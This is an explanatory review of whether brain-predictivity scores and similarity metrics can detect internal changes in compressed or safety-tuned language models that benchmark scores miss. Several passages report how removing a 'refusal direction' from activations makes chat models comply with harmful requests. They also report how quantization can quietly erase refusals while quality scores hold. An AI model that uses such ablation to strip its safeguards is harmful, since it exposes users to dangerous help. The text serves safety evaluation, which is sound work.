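# Can brain predictivity and representational similarity detect changes in compressed or safety-tuned language models that benchmarks miss?

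## What can change inside a language model while its benchmark scores hold?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After its main training, developers compress the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and train it further so that it follows requests and refuses harmful ones. To check that a change did no damage, they usually compare the model's benchmark scores from before and after.

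Two other checks use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Brain predictivity measures how well these activations predict recordings of people's brains as they read or hear the same text. Similarity metrics such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare the changed model's activations with those of the original. Either check is useful only if something can go wrong inside a model without changing its benchmark scores. Researchers have measured large changes while scores stayed steady, at least in compressed models. It is less clear how many of those changes only an internal check could find.

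### Layers and activations

A model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between tokens and transforms every list. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, the stack has 32 layers and each list holds 4,096 numbers. A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text; many papers call them hidden states or internal representations. A last step turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

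Weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies its activations. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. Compression and tuning mainly change the weights, which shifts the activations by different amounts on different texts.

### What compression and tuning alter

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits. Most models are released with 16 bits per weight. Four bits allow only 16 values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights. The 27-billion-parameter model in Blagojevich and Sunderland's *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) shrank from 54 to 16.6 gigabytes in a 4-bit format.

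Rounding a model's weights introduces errors into its activations. Suppose one activation is 2 × 0.37 + 7 × (−0.12) = −0.10, where 0.37 and −0.12 are the weights. If the allowed weight values lie 0.1 apart, the weights round to 0.4 and −0.1, and the activation becomes 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.10, which reverses its sign. A real layer adds up thousands of such terms, so the errors partly cancel, but some error still reaches the next layer.

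The common methods limit that remainder in different ways. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, describe GPTQ as using second-derivative information to minimise reconstruction error. It rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to keep the layer's output close to the original. AWQ finds the weights that multiply large activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. SmoothQuant is used when activations must also fit into few bits. A few activations are far larger than the rest and would use up the whole range, so SmoothQuant divides them by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. The product is unchanged until rounding begins. All three methods need a little sample text for calibration. For example, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization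 on Clinical Benchmarks*, calibrated GPTQ on 128 samples of Wikipedia text.

Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B lost some factual recall when quantized to 4 bits and all of it at 2 bits. The damage at 2 bits would show up on any benchmark, so the useful range for studying hidden changes is from about 8 bits down to 4 or 3.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute little. In the sum above, it would delete −0.12, and the result would jump from −0.10 to 0.74. The assumption fails here because the small weight multiplies a large activation. The Wanda method ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of the activation it multiplies. It would delete 0.37 instead, since 2 × 0.37 is less than 7 × 0.12.

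Compression is supposed to leave behaviour alone, whereas tuning is supposed to change it. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests. Safety tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Both draw on the same three techniques:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers, and the training raises the probability of those answers.
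- In preference-based tuning, raters choose the better of two answers, and the training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model or a fixed rule scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Safety tuning therefore differs from instruction tuning in its choice of examples and scores. Developers often mix the two in one training run, and researchers then need a copy of the model trained without the safety tuning to attribute a change in the activations to it.

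### Tests of outputs and readings of activations

A behavioural benchmark is a test scored only from a model's outputs. Some measure ability, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A test that counts how many harmful requests a model refuses is also behavioural, but it doesn't measure ability, and reports on compressed models usually leave it out.

A linear probe examines a model's internal activations rather than its behaviour. A researcher records the activations on many sentences, labels the sentences (past or present tense, say) and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses it when it answers.

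A refusal direction is a related tool that is more closely tied to behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it as a difference of means. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives the version for one layer, which is the average activation over prompts that the model refused minus the average over prompts that it did not refuse. If these averages were (1, 5) and (1, 2), the direction would be (0, 3), and only the second number would matter for refusal. Removing the direction from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it, which gives h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length one. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. When they added the direction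 instead, the models refused harmless requests.

Later work suggests that one direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing capability or an unclear request. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. According to that study, a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safety tuning) has stopped it from refusing. A single refusal direction is therefore a useful summary of one model at one layer, but it can leave out part of what safety tuning added.

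### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 test questions right. If compression then makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the score is still 70, although ten answers have changed.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if the original and modified models both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α. If each model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, they might share all 70 correct answers or only 40. If they share only 40, then 30 correct answers have become wrong and 30 wrong answers have become correct, without changing the score.

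In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted how many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right when they compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original, while flips reached 13.6 percent. When they pruned a model with Wanda, flips rose steadily as they removed more weights, but accuracy barely changed.

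Gains in right answers roughly balance losses, although a damaged model might be expected to lose more than it gains. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best option. Rounding noise changes an answer mostly when that gap is small, and gaps are smaller where the model is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 on right answers and 0.434 on wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme accordingly changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer on a four-option question changes, it also has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming correct, so gains and losses are roughly equal.

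The effect persists in newer models. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models that pick one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model changed 1,000 answers: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. The net loss was six correct answers, and accuracy stayed at 83.7 percent. Almost nine in ten of the changes were on the roughly one-sixth of questions where the original model gave its top option a probability below 70 percent. *HiFA4* (2026) reports a higher rate of change for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Running its attention computation in 4 bits changed about 16 percent of its MMLU predictions. Of the roughly 14,000 questions, 1,071 went from right to wrong. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 1.1 points.

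Some answers flip even when the model stays the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same server, switched to other serving software and changed how many requests the model processed at once, and these steps alone changed between 0 and 0.92 percent of answers. On their common set of 2,400 questions, the larger model's 4-bit version in the same format flipped 84 answers, well above the 22 flipped by the noisiest restart. One of its 8-bit versions flipped 25, which is hard to distinguish from that restart. Comparing two models therefore requires a repeat run of the same model to measure how many answers flip without any change to it.

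A flip can also be a kind of mistake the original model already made. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied quantized models that act as agents and call software tools. The damage occurred where the model's top two options were nearly tied, so noise could move the second above the first. That second option was usually an error the original model made from time to time, and only 0.18 percent of the failures were new. This suggests that quantization mostly makes a model's existing weaknesses more frequent, which reduces reliability but is easier to anticipate than wholly new behaviour.

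### Changes that the tested outputs do not use

A benchmark score can stay the same because newly correct answers offset newly incorrect ones, or because the change inside the model doesn't affect its answers to the benchmark's questions.

A toy model might have only two activations per input, written (a, b). It refuses to answer when b is above 1; otherwise, it answers "yes" when a is above 2. On a harmless exam question, the original model computes (3, 0.5) and answers "yes". Compression then shrinks b to a fifth of its value. The same question now gives (3, 0.1), so the activations have changed but the answer is still "yes". No answers would change on a whole benchmark of harmless questions. On a harmful request, however, the original computes (3, 4) and refuses, while the compressed model computes (3, 0.8) and complies.

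A model's next-token probabilities can change while its top choice stays the same. Suppose the original model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models choose the first option. Researchers use two measures of this change. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one list of probabilities into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums p × log(p/q) over the options, where p is the original model's probability and q is the changed model's. Here it is about 0.23.

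In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) quantized Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. Accuracy went from 68.9 to 68.7 percent and 4.84 percent of answers flipped, yet total variation was 0.56. Total variation was measured over the whole vocabulary at the token right after the prompt, whereas accuracy compares only the two complete answers. The 0.56 therefore does not mean that 56 percent of the answers were damaged, and much of the change was probably among tokens that PIQA does not score.

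In a stricter set-up, output divergence closely tracks changes in token choice. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) fed identical text to original models and to 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies, and measured how often the most probable next token changed. Across 19 models and nine kinds of perturbation, this rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, a measure of output divergence. Total variation therefore gives a fair estimate of how often token choices change.

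The size of a change in a model's outputs doesn't show how much harm the change did. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, that had the same KL divergence from the original on grade-school mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. The version made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 accuracy points, while the one made with Wanda, another pruning method, gained 4.8. The size of drift, the difference between the changed model's activations and the original's, likewise doesn't show whether the change matters.

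### Refusals lost while other scores held

The two-number model above lost its refusals but kept its exam answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B. Compressing the model to 4 bits lowered its score on MedQA, a medical licensing test, from 59.6 to 58.9 percent and moved its scores on two other multiple-choice medical tests by half a point or less. Of 450 harmful medical requests, the original refused 37.3 percent and the 4-bit version 30.7 percent, or about 30 fewer. Qwen2.5-7B's ability scores were among the steadiest of the five models in the study, so anyone looking only at those scores would have missed the drop in refusals. The evidence is limited because the study identified refusals by keyword search, and because Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often after the same compression.

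*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. The study covers 45 quantized versions of six models, none above the seven-billion-parameter class. It looked for versions whose text quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10, and found nine, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, and the other two were among the 34 versions in formats for the program llama.cpp. Language models judged the refusals, and all nine versions still met the criteria under a second judge.

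"Quality" here means mainly BERTScore, which rates how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. It is not an ability benchmark, and it did not always stay constant. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model under GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points and BERTScore rose by more than 8. An engineer who treated a large change in either direction as a warning would have stopped that version. The three-billion-parameter Llama model under GPTQ is more troubling because its refusals fell by 21 points while its BERTScore did not change.

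Other studies also found that compression can change a model's safety, but the effect varies. Twagirayezu and Mitra summarise two from 2025, *Q-resafe* by Chen and colleagues and a test by Kharinaev and colleagues of 66 quantized versions of four models. Quantization weakened safety in both, and no method was safe for every model and bit width. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hong and colleagues, which found that compression sometimes strengthens refusal and that moderate 4-bit quantization can preserve or even improve a model's trustworthiness. The effect can't be predicted from the number of bits, so it has to be tested.

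All these measurements concern compression. Benchmarks could miss changes from safety tuning in the same two ways, since the arithmetic does not depend on what changed the weights, but this is an inference that none of the studies above tested.

### The bar for an internal metric

Accuracy scores miss the changes described so far, but simple behavioural tests detect most of them. Comparing the two models' answers question by question reveals flips, and this requires no new run if the answers were saved. Measuring output divergence takes one more pass over the same text. Sending harmful requests and counting the refusals revealed the lost refusals. Brain predictivity or CKA would have to improve on these tests, because detecting changes that MMLU misses would show little about their added value.

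A change could escape every possible behavioural test only if it altered no output on any input, and such a change would harm no user. In practice, nobody can test every input, so a change may go unnoticed because it affects only requests that no one thought to try. In the two-number model, b fell from 0.5 to 0.1 on ordinary exam questions, so comparing activations could have revealed the change before anyone wrote a refusal test. To be useful in this way, a metric must respond to such a change on ordinary text by more than the variation between repeat runs, and it must distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

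Kadadekar tested one internal measure against this sort of standard. In the AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original's stayed above 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction, even when the version had lost most of its refusals. The measure therefore could not distinguish those versions from the safe ones, although a simple count of refusals could.

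## How is a brain-predictivity score computed?

Brain predictivity measures how well a model's activations predict recordings of people's brains. The original and the changed model each get a score, and a gap between the scores would indicate a change. Kadadekar's refusal-direction measure instead compared a compressed model with its original.

The predictions come from an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain recordings from a language model's activations. Fitting the regression to the brain data leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

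### What the scanner records

Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood, and the scanner measures the resulting change in blood oxygen. Each scan gives one number per voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres wide. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) describes a voxel as the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Each voxel contains many neurons, so its number is a coarse average of their activity.

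fMRI locates activity well but times it poorly. The blood response peaks about six seconds after the stimulus, according to Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing*. A storyteller speaking three words a second says about 18 more words in that time, so each scan mixes the responses to many words.

### From a story to a prediction

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, applied the usual procedure to both full and compressed models. It went as follows:

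1. Nine people listened to 11 stories from The Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling programme, while a scanner recorded their brains every two seconds. Ten stories gave 3,737 scans for fitting the regression, and the last gave 291 for testing it.
2. The language model read the transcripts word by word, seeing each word together with at most 20 words before it. The researchers saved the activations at every layer.
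3. About six words fall within one scan. The researchers combined the words' activations into one list per scan, using a filter that gives most weight to words spoken close to that moment.
4. They gave the regression four copies of these lists, each with a different delay, to cover the eight seconds before each scan.
5. For every voxel in every person, they fitted a regression on the ten training stories, used it to predict the recording for the eleventh, and correlated the prediction with the real recording.

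The regression uses delayed copies because the blood response differs from voxel to voxel. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, explains that these copies let the regression learn the timing of each voxel's response from the data instead of assuming one shape for all. Because of the 20-word limit in the second step, the activations would not show damage from compression that harmed only a model's use of text from several pages back.

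In the fifth step, the regression predicts a voxel's recording at scan t as a weighted sum of the inputs, x_t · w. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so the four copies make 16,384 inputs, each with its own weight. With only 3,737 scans to learn these weights from, ordinary regression could match the training recordings perfectly, including their noise, and then poorly predict the recordings for a new story.

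Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) gives the usual objective, which for a single voxel is to choose the w that minimises

Σ_t (y_t − x_t · w)² + λ Σ_j w_j²

The first sum is the squared error over all training scans, where y_t is the real recording. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. If X is the table of inputs with one row per scan, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

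With a single input, the formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 50 and Σx² is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with λ = 100. A larger λ pulls the weight closer to zero, and researchers pick the value that predicts best on data set aside for this purpose. Oota and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000 on a random tenth of the training scans.

The score for a voxel is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real recordings of the held-out story. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Correlations for single voxels are noisy. If all 291 test scans were independent, chance would typically move a correlation by about 1/√291, or 0.06, and the real effect is larger because the slow blood response makes neighbouring scans similar. Researchers therefore average over many voxels and several people before comparing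 models.

### Dividing by the noise ceiling

No model could reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording comes from the scanner itself or from brain activity unrelated to the story. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation possible given this noise. If a voxel's correlation is 0.12 and its ceiling is 0.30, its normalized score is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The model then explains 0.40², or 16 percent, of the explainable variance, not 40 percent, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation.

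Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give a formula for the true ceiling in the simplest case, where a text always evokes the same response and each recording adds independent noise. If the response has variance S, the noise has variance N and researchers average k recordings, then

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/k))

If the noise has ten times the variance of the response, the ceiling is √(1/11), or 0.30, for one recording and 0.48 for the average of three.

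Nobody can observe S directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well recordings agree. They can record the same person twice, as Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) note in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*. Experiments with stories usually play each story once, so researchers compare recordings from different people instead. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, predicted one person's recordings from other people's, using the same kind of regression they used for language models. They repeated this with groups of different sizes and extrapolated to an infinitely large group. Their ceilings for three datasets were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20.

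Normalized scores can exceed 1, which would be impossible if the ceiling were exact. Oota and colleagues report average scores of 1.01 for two uncompressed Qwen2.5 models in the angular gyrus, a region involved in processing meaning. Chance plays a part, but a likely cause is that the ceiling was estimated too low, not that the models predicted noise.

This can happen because the recordings used to estimate the ceiling are noisy too. Suppose one person's recording, with the same noise as above, is correlated with the average of eight others. Even if all nine brains respond identically, the expected correlation is only 1/√(11 × 2.25), or 0.20, because some noise remains in the average. A perfect model has no scanner noise in its activations, so it would reach 0.30, giving a normalized score of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Extrapolating to infinitely many people is meant to remove this bias, but people's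 brains also respond differently, and Maier and colleagues found that every existing method underestimates the true ceiling in some settings.

Dividing by a very low ceiling can also distort a voxel's score. If the ceiling is 0.02, a chance correlation of 0.06 becomes a score of 3. Oota and colleagues therefore excluded voxels with ceilings below 0.05, to keep only those that respond reliably to the stories.

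A wrong ceiling matters less for comparing two versions of a model on the same recordings, because it scales both scores equally. It can still exaggerate the difference between them. With a ceiling of 0.30, a difference of 0.01 between normalized scores is a difference of only 0.003 between the raw correlations.

### Choosing the best layer

Researchers fit a separate encoding model for each layer, and scores vary widely between layers. For the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, Oota and colleagues report scores in the angular gyrus from 0.54 at the first layer to 1.01 at layer 22. Most papers report only the highest value as the model's score.

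Taking the highest of many noisy values biases the result upwards. If 36 layers were all equally good and each measurement had an independent error of about 0.02, the highest would on average be about 0.04 too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because adjacent layers have similar activations and so similar errors. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025), a study of audio models, warns of optimistic results from this practice. The remedy it describes is to choose the layer on one part of the data and compute the score on another. Schrimpf and colleagues used a similar split to check their choice of layers.

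Reporting only the best layer's score can also hide damage, however the data are split. Suppose layers 20 and 21 of a model score 0.90 and 0.89. If compression lowers layer 20's score to 0.70 and leaves layer 21's unchanged, the reported score falls by only 0.01. Publishing the scores of all layers would reveal the drop.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without having to learn which activations go with which voxel, as an encoding model does. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because a model's units and a brain's voxels have no natural one-to-one match. RSA measures how different each pair of stimuli is within the model and within the brain, then compares the two sets of differences. Each set forms a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one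 column per stimulus.

Take four sentences:

- A: "The dog barked."
- B: "The cat slept."
- C: "The bank raised its rates."
- D: "The judge delayed the trial."

Suppose a model's two activations are (1, 1) for sentence A, (1, 2) for B, (5, 1) for C and (5, 4) for D. The distance between A and D is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The four sentences make six pairs, and the table lists each pair's entry in the model and brain matrices, with invented values for the brain. The last column shows the model's distances when its first activation is a fifth as large.

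| Pair | Distance in the model | Dissimilarity in the brain | Distance in the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C–D | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A–C | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B–C | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| B–D | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A–D | 5.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Researchers usually compare the matrices by rank, since the units differ. The six pairs have almost the same order in the model and the brain, with only A–C and B–C swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.94. In both, the two animal sentences are similar to each other and different from the other two. In the changed model, the first activation separates the animal sentences from the rest less strongly, and the correlation drops to 0.43.

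RSA needs fewer stimuli than regression because it has no weights to fit. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) uses RSA for this reason. Participants thought up unusual uses for everyday objects, and each person saw only about 23 objects in that task. But basic RSA can't ignore activations unrelated to brain activity. For example, the few very large activations that SmoothQuant rescales can dominate the distances.

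### Brain-Score

Encoding models are as old as RSA. Karamolegkou and colleagues trace them to a 2008 study by Mitchell and colleagues, who predicted fMRI recordings for 60 nouns from word co-occurrence statistics. In 2018 *Brain-Score* used such comparisons to create a public ranking of image-recognition networks, scoring them on brain recordings and behaviour. Other researchers could submit their own networks through its website.

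Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to language in 2021. They tested 43 models on two fMRI datasets and one set of recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, and kept only voxels or electrodes that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. The best model, GPT2-xl, scored close to 100 percent of the ceiling on two datasets and 32 percent on the third. A ceiling that is too low would also produce scores near 100 percent, so these results don't necessarily show that the problem is nearly solved for those two datasets. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) used a larger set of benchmarks and found that models still have room to improve.

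Brain-Score is now an open-source platform with dozens of datasets, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* project page. Its language library can score any compatible model with a single command. Brain-Score's documentation defines a score of 1 as matching the data up to the ceiling. MIT's undated *Brain-Score Language* page lists a public ranking of language models as coming soon.

### Changes that leave the score the same

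Some changes to a model's activations, however large, cannot affect an encoding score. This follows from the algebra of regression.

Suppose a change multiplies the table of activations X by an invertible matrix A, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo it. The old regression predicted Xw. On the new activations, the weights A⁻¹w give XA · A⁻¹w = Xw, the same predictions as before. Regression without a penalty will find these weights, so the score stays the same. (Strictly, this requires enough scans to determine the weights uniquely. With more inputs than scans, predictions for new text can differ.)

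Compression made this kind of change to the toy model in the previous section when it shrank the activation b to a fifth of its original value. A regression could compensate by multiplying its weight on b by five, but the model stopped refusing because its refusal threshold stayed at 1.

Ridge regression compensates less for a shrunken input, because a weight five times as large makes the penalty on that weight 25 times as large. Take the single input from earlier, with λ = 100. An input value of 2 contributed 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the prediction. After the input shrinks to a fifth, Σxy is 10 and Σx² is 4, so the weight is 10/104, or 0.096. The input value is now 0.4, and its contribution falls to 0.04. If b had helped to predict a voxel, losing most of its contribution would lower the score.

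With λ fixed, rotations (including reflections) are the only linear changes to the features that are guaranteed to leave ridge predictions unchanged. A rotation R turns the best weights w into Rᵀw, which has the same length as w and therefore the same penalty. Other invertible changes alter the length of some weight vectors, and therefore their penalty.

Data preparation can change this rule. Oota and colleagues rescaled every input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before they fitted the regression. In the toy model, this step would restore b to its old size, and the score would be identical to the original's even if the participants had read harmful requests. But rotations would no longer leave the score exactly unchanged, because rescaling after a rotation stretches the activations along different directions. Researchers who use brain predictivity to look for changes therefore need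 to report how they scaled the inputs.

Rounding errors from real compression vary from text to text in ways that no single matrix can undo, so some of the drift can still affect the score.

The score can also miss changes because of the choice of text. Ridge weights are a combination of the rows of X, so a direction in which the activations never vary during the training stories gets a weight of exactly zero, even though it may matter a great deal on other inputs. A refusal direction could be close to this case, since stories told on stage rarely include requests for help with a crime. If the activations hardly vary along it during a story, safety tuning or compression could change them along that direction on harmful requests and leave the brain score almost unchanged. Activations may also vary along a direction without helping to predict any voxel. The regression then gives that direction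 little weight, and a change there affects the score only if it makes the direction more useful for predicting the recordings.

Two models can get the same score while making different predictions. If each model's predictions correlate at 0.12 with a voxel's recording, the correlation between the two sets of predictions can be anywhere from 2 × 0.12² − 1, or −0.97, to 1. For a model and its compressed copy, that correlation will normally be near the top of the range, but the score doesn't measure it. Scores are also averaged across voxels, so a compressed model can predict some voxels better and others worse than the original and still get the same overall score.

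## Does brain predictivity fall when a model is compressed?

In the only detailed study so far, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Oota and colleagues found that most compressed models had about the same brain predictivity as the originals. Scores fell under one quantization method, GPTQ, and fell sharply in a small model with half its weights removed. But the brain recordings are noisy enough to hide small losses, and some of the published values are hard to explain.

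### What the study compared

The models came from the Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), LLaMA 3 (Meta) and DeepSeek-R1 families and ranged from about 1 billion (1B) to 14 billion (14B) parameters. Each model processed transcripts of the Moth Radio Hour stories that nine people had heard in the scanner. The scores below are correlations at each model's best layer, divided by the noise ceiling.

Oota and colleagues quantized the models with AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant. They also pruned two Qwen models by setting the 10, 25 or 50 percent of linear-layer weights with the smallest magnitudes to zero. They did not retrain any model afterwards, so the scores reflect the compression alone.

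GPTQ's lower scores on Qwen2.5-3B could partly reflect stronger compression. It shrank the model from 6.1 gigabytes to 2.1, compared with 2.7 for AWQ and 4.0 for SmoothQuant. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B were nearly the same size and GPTQ still scored lower.

### Scores after quantization

The table gives each version's average score across participants.

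| Model | Original | AWQ | SmoothQuant | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.836 | 0.828 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.896 | 0.881 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.929 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.870 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.754 |

GPTQ has the lowest score in every row. Its largest effect was on the 1B LLaMA model, which lost 9 percent of its score.

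AWQ raised the scores of all three Qwen models. It raised the 7B model's score by 0.020, while GPTQ lowered it by the same amount, and both changes were statistically significant. Rounding the weights can't have added to the model's knowledge of language, so AWQ's gain more likely came from altered activations that happened to suit the regression better. GPTQ's loss could have a similar cause. A change of this size is therefore weak evidence of damage.

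Oota and colleagues also mapped the changes across the cortex, voxel by voxel. In Qwen2.5-3B, GPTQ lowered predictivity in many scattered regions. AWQ raised it in a few places, including the angular gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, another language area. The two maps can't be fully compared because the GPTQ map highlights losses and the AWQ map highlights gains. After quantization, the most predictive layer was usually the same as in the original model or one or two layers away.

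### How small a loss could the study detect?

Oota and colleagues tested each change with a paired t-test, which subtracts the compressed model's score from the original model's for each person. Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives t. A large t means the change was too consistent across people to be likely due to chance.

Comparing the two versions within each participant removes much of the variation between people. The scores for Qwen2.5-3B have a standard deviation of 0.08 across participants, mostly because some people's recordings are easier to predict than others'. But a recording that is easy to predict raises the scores of both versions, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

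GPTQ lowered this model's brain predictivity by an average of 0.014, which fell just short of statistical significance (t = 2.24). With nine people, t must exceed 2.31 to reach the usual 5 percent level. The standard error was 0.014 / 2.24 = 0.00625, so the drop needed to exceed 2.31 × 0.00625 = 0.0144, or about 1.6 percent of the original score.

The published statistics fit six participants better than nine, and a smaller sample would raise the threshold. One comparison has t = 3.16 and a reported p-value of 0.025, which is correct for six participants. Nine would give 0.013. In another table, the ratio of standard deviation to standard error is √6, which also implies six participants. The brain maps for Qwen2.5 cover six people too. If the tests used six, t must exceed 2.57, and the threshold for Qwen2.5-3B rises to 0.016.

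The same calculation for the other models gives very different thresholds:

| Model | Loss under GPTQ | t | Smallest significant loss, nine people | Smallest significant loss, six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 | 6.20 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.014 | 2.24 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.059 | 2.57 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.076 | 6.64 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

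Even a true loss exactly at the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. The true loss in Qwen2.5-3B would have to be about 0.02 to be detected 80% of the time.

A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that compression preserved brain predictivity. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPTQ's effect on Qwen2.5-3B runs from roughly no loss to a loss of 0.03. AWQ lowered the 3B LLaMA model's score by 0.047, more than three times GPTQ's loss on Qwen2.5-3B, but the effect varied so much between participants that it was not significant. Oota and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AWQ generally preserves brain predictivity.

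These tests also account only for variation between people, because the study reports one copy of each quantized model and everyone heard the same ten-minute test story. GPTQ's rounding depends on its calibration text, so different text would produce slightly different weights and perhaps a different score. Another test story could also change the result. The researchers repeated part of the study using brain recordings made while the same people read the stories, but only for uncompressed models.

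### Pruned models

Pruning lowered the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.924 to 0.910 at 10 percent, 0.908 at 25 percent and 0.907 at 50 percent. Oota and colleagues describe these scores as preserved, but they call the same score of 0.910 under GPTQ a modest loss. By that standard, the pruned models also show a loss. The paper reports no paired test for the pruned models, so it is unclear whether any of their losses are significant.

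Other comparisons do support the claim that GPTQ tends to lower brain predictivity. It scored significantly below AWQ and SmoothQuant on this model, and significantly below the original on Qwen2.5-7B and the two smaller LLaMA models. However, these results do not show that GPTQ and pruning differ in their effect on Qwen2.5-3B.

Stable scores after light pruning are unsurprising. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest 10 percent of them account for only 0.05 percent of the sum of squared weights, the smallest 25 percent for 0.8 percent, and the smallest half for 7 percent. For inputs unrelated to the weights, removing them typically causes an error in the layer's output equal to the square root of this share, or about 2, 9 and 27 percent of the output's size. Real inputs are related to the weights, and errors can build up from layer to layer, but on this estimate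 only the 50 percent setting is a demanding test.

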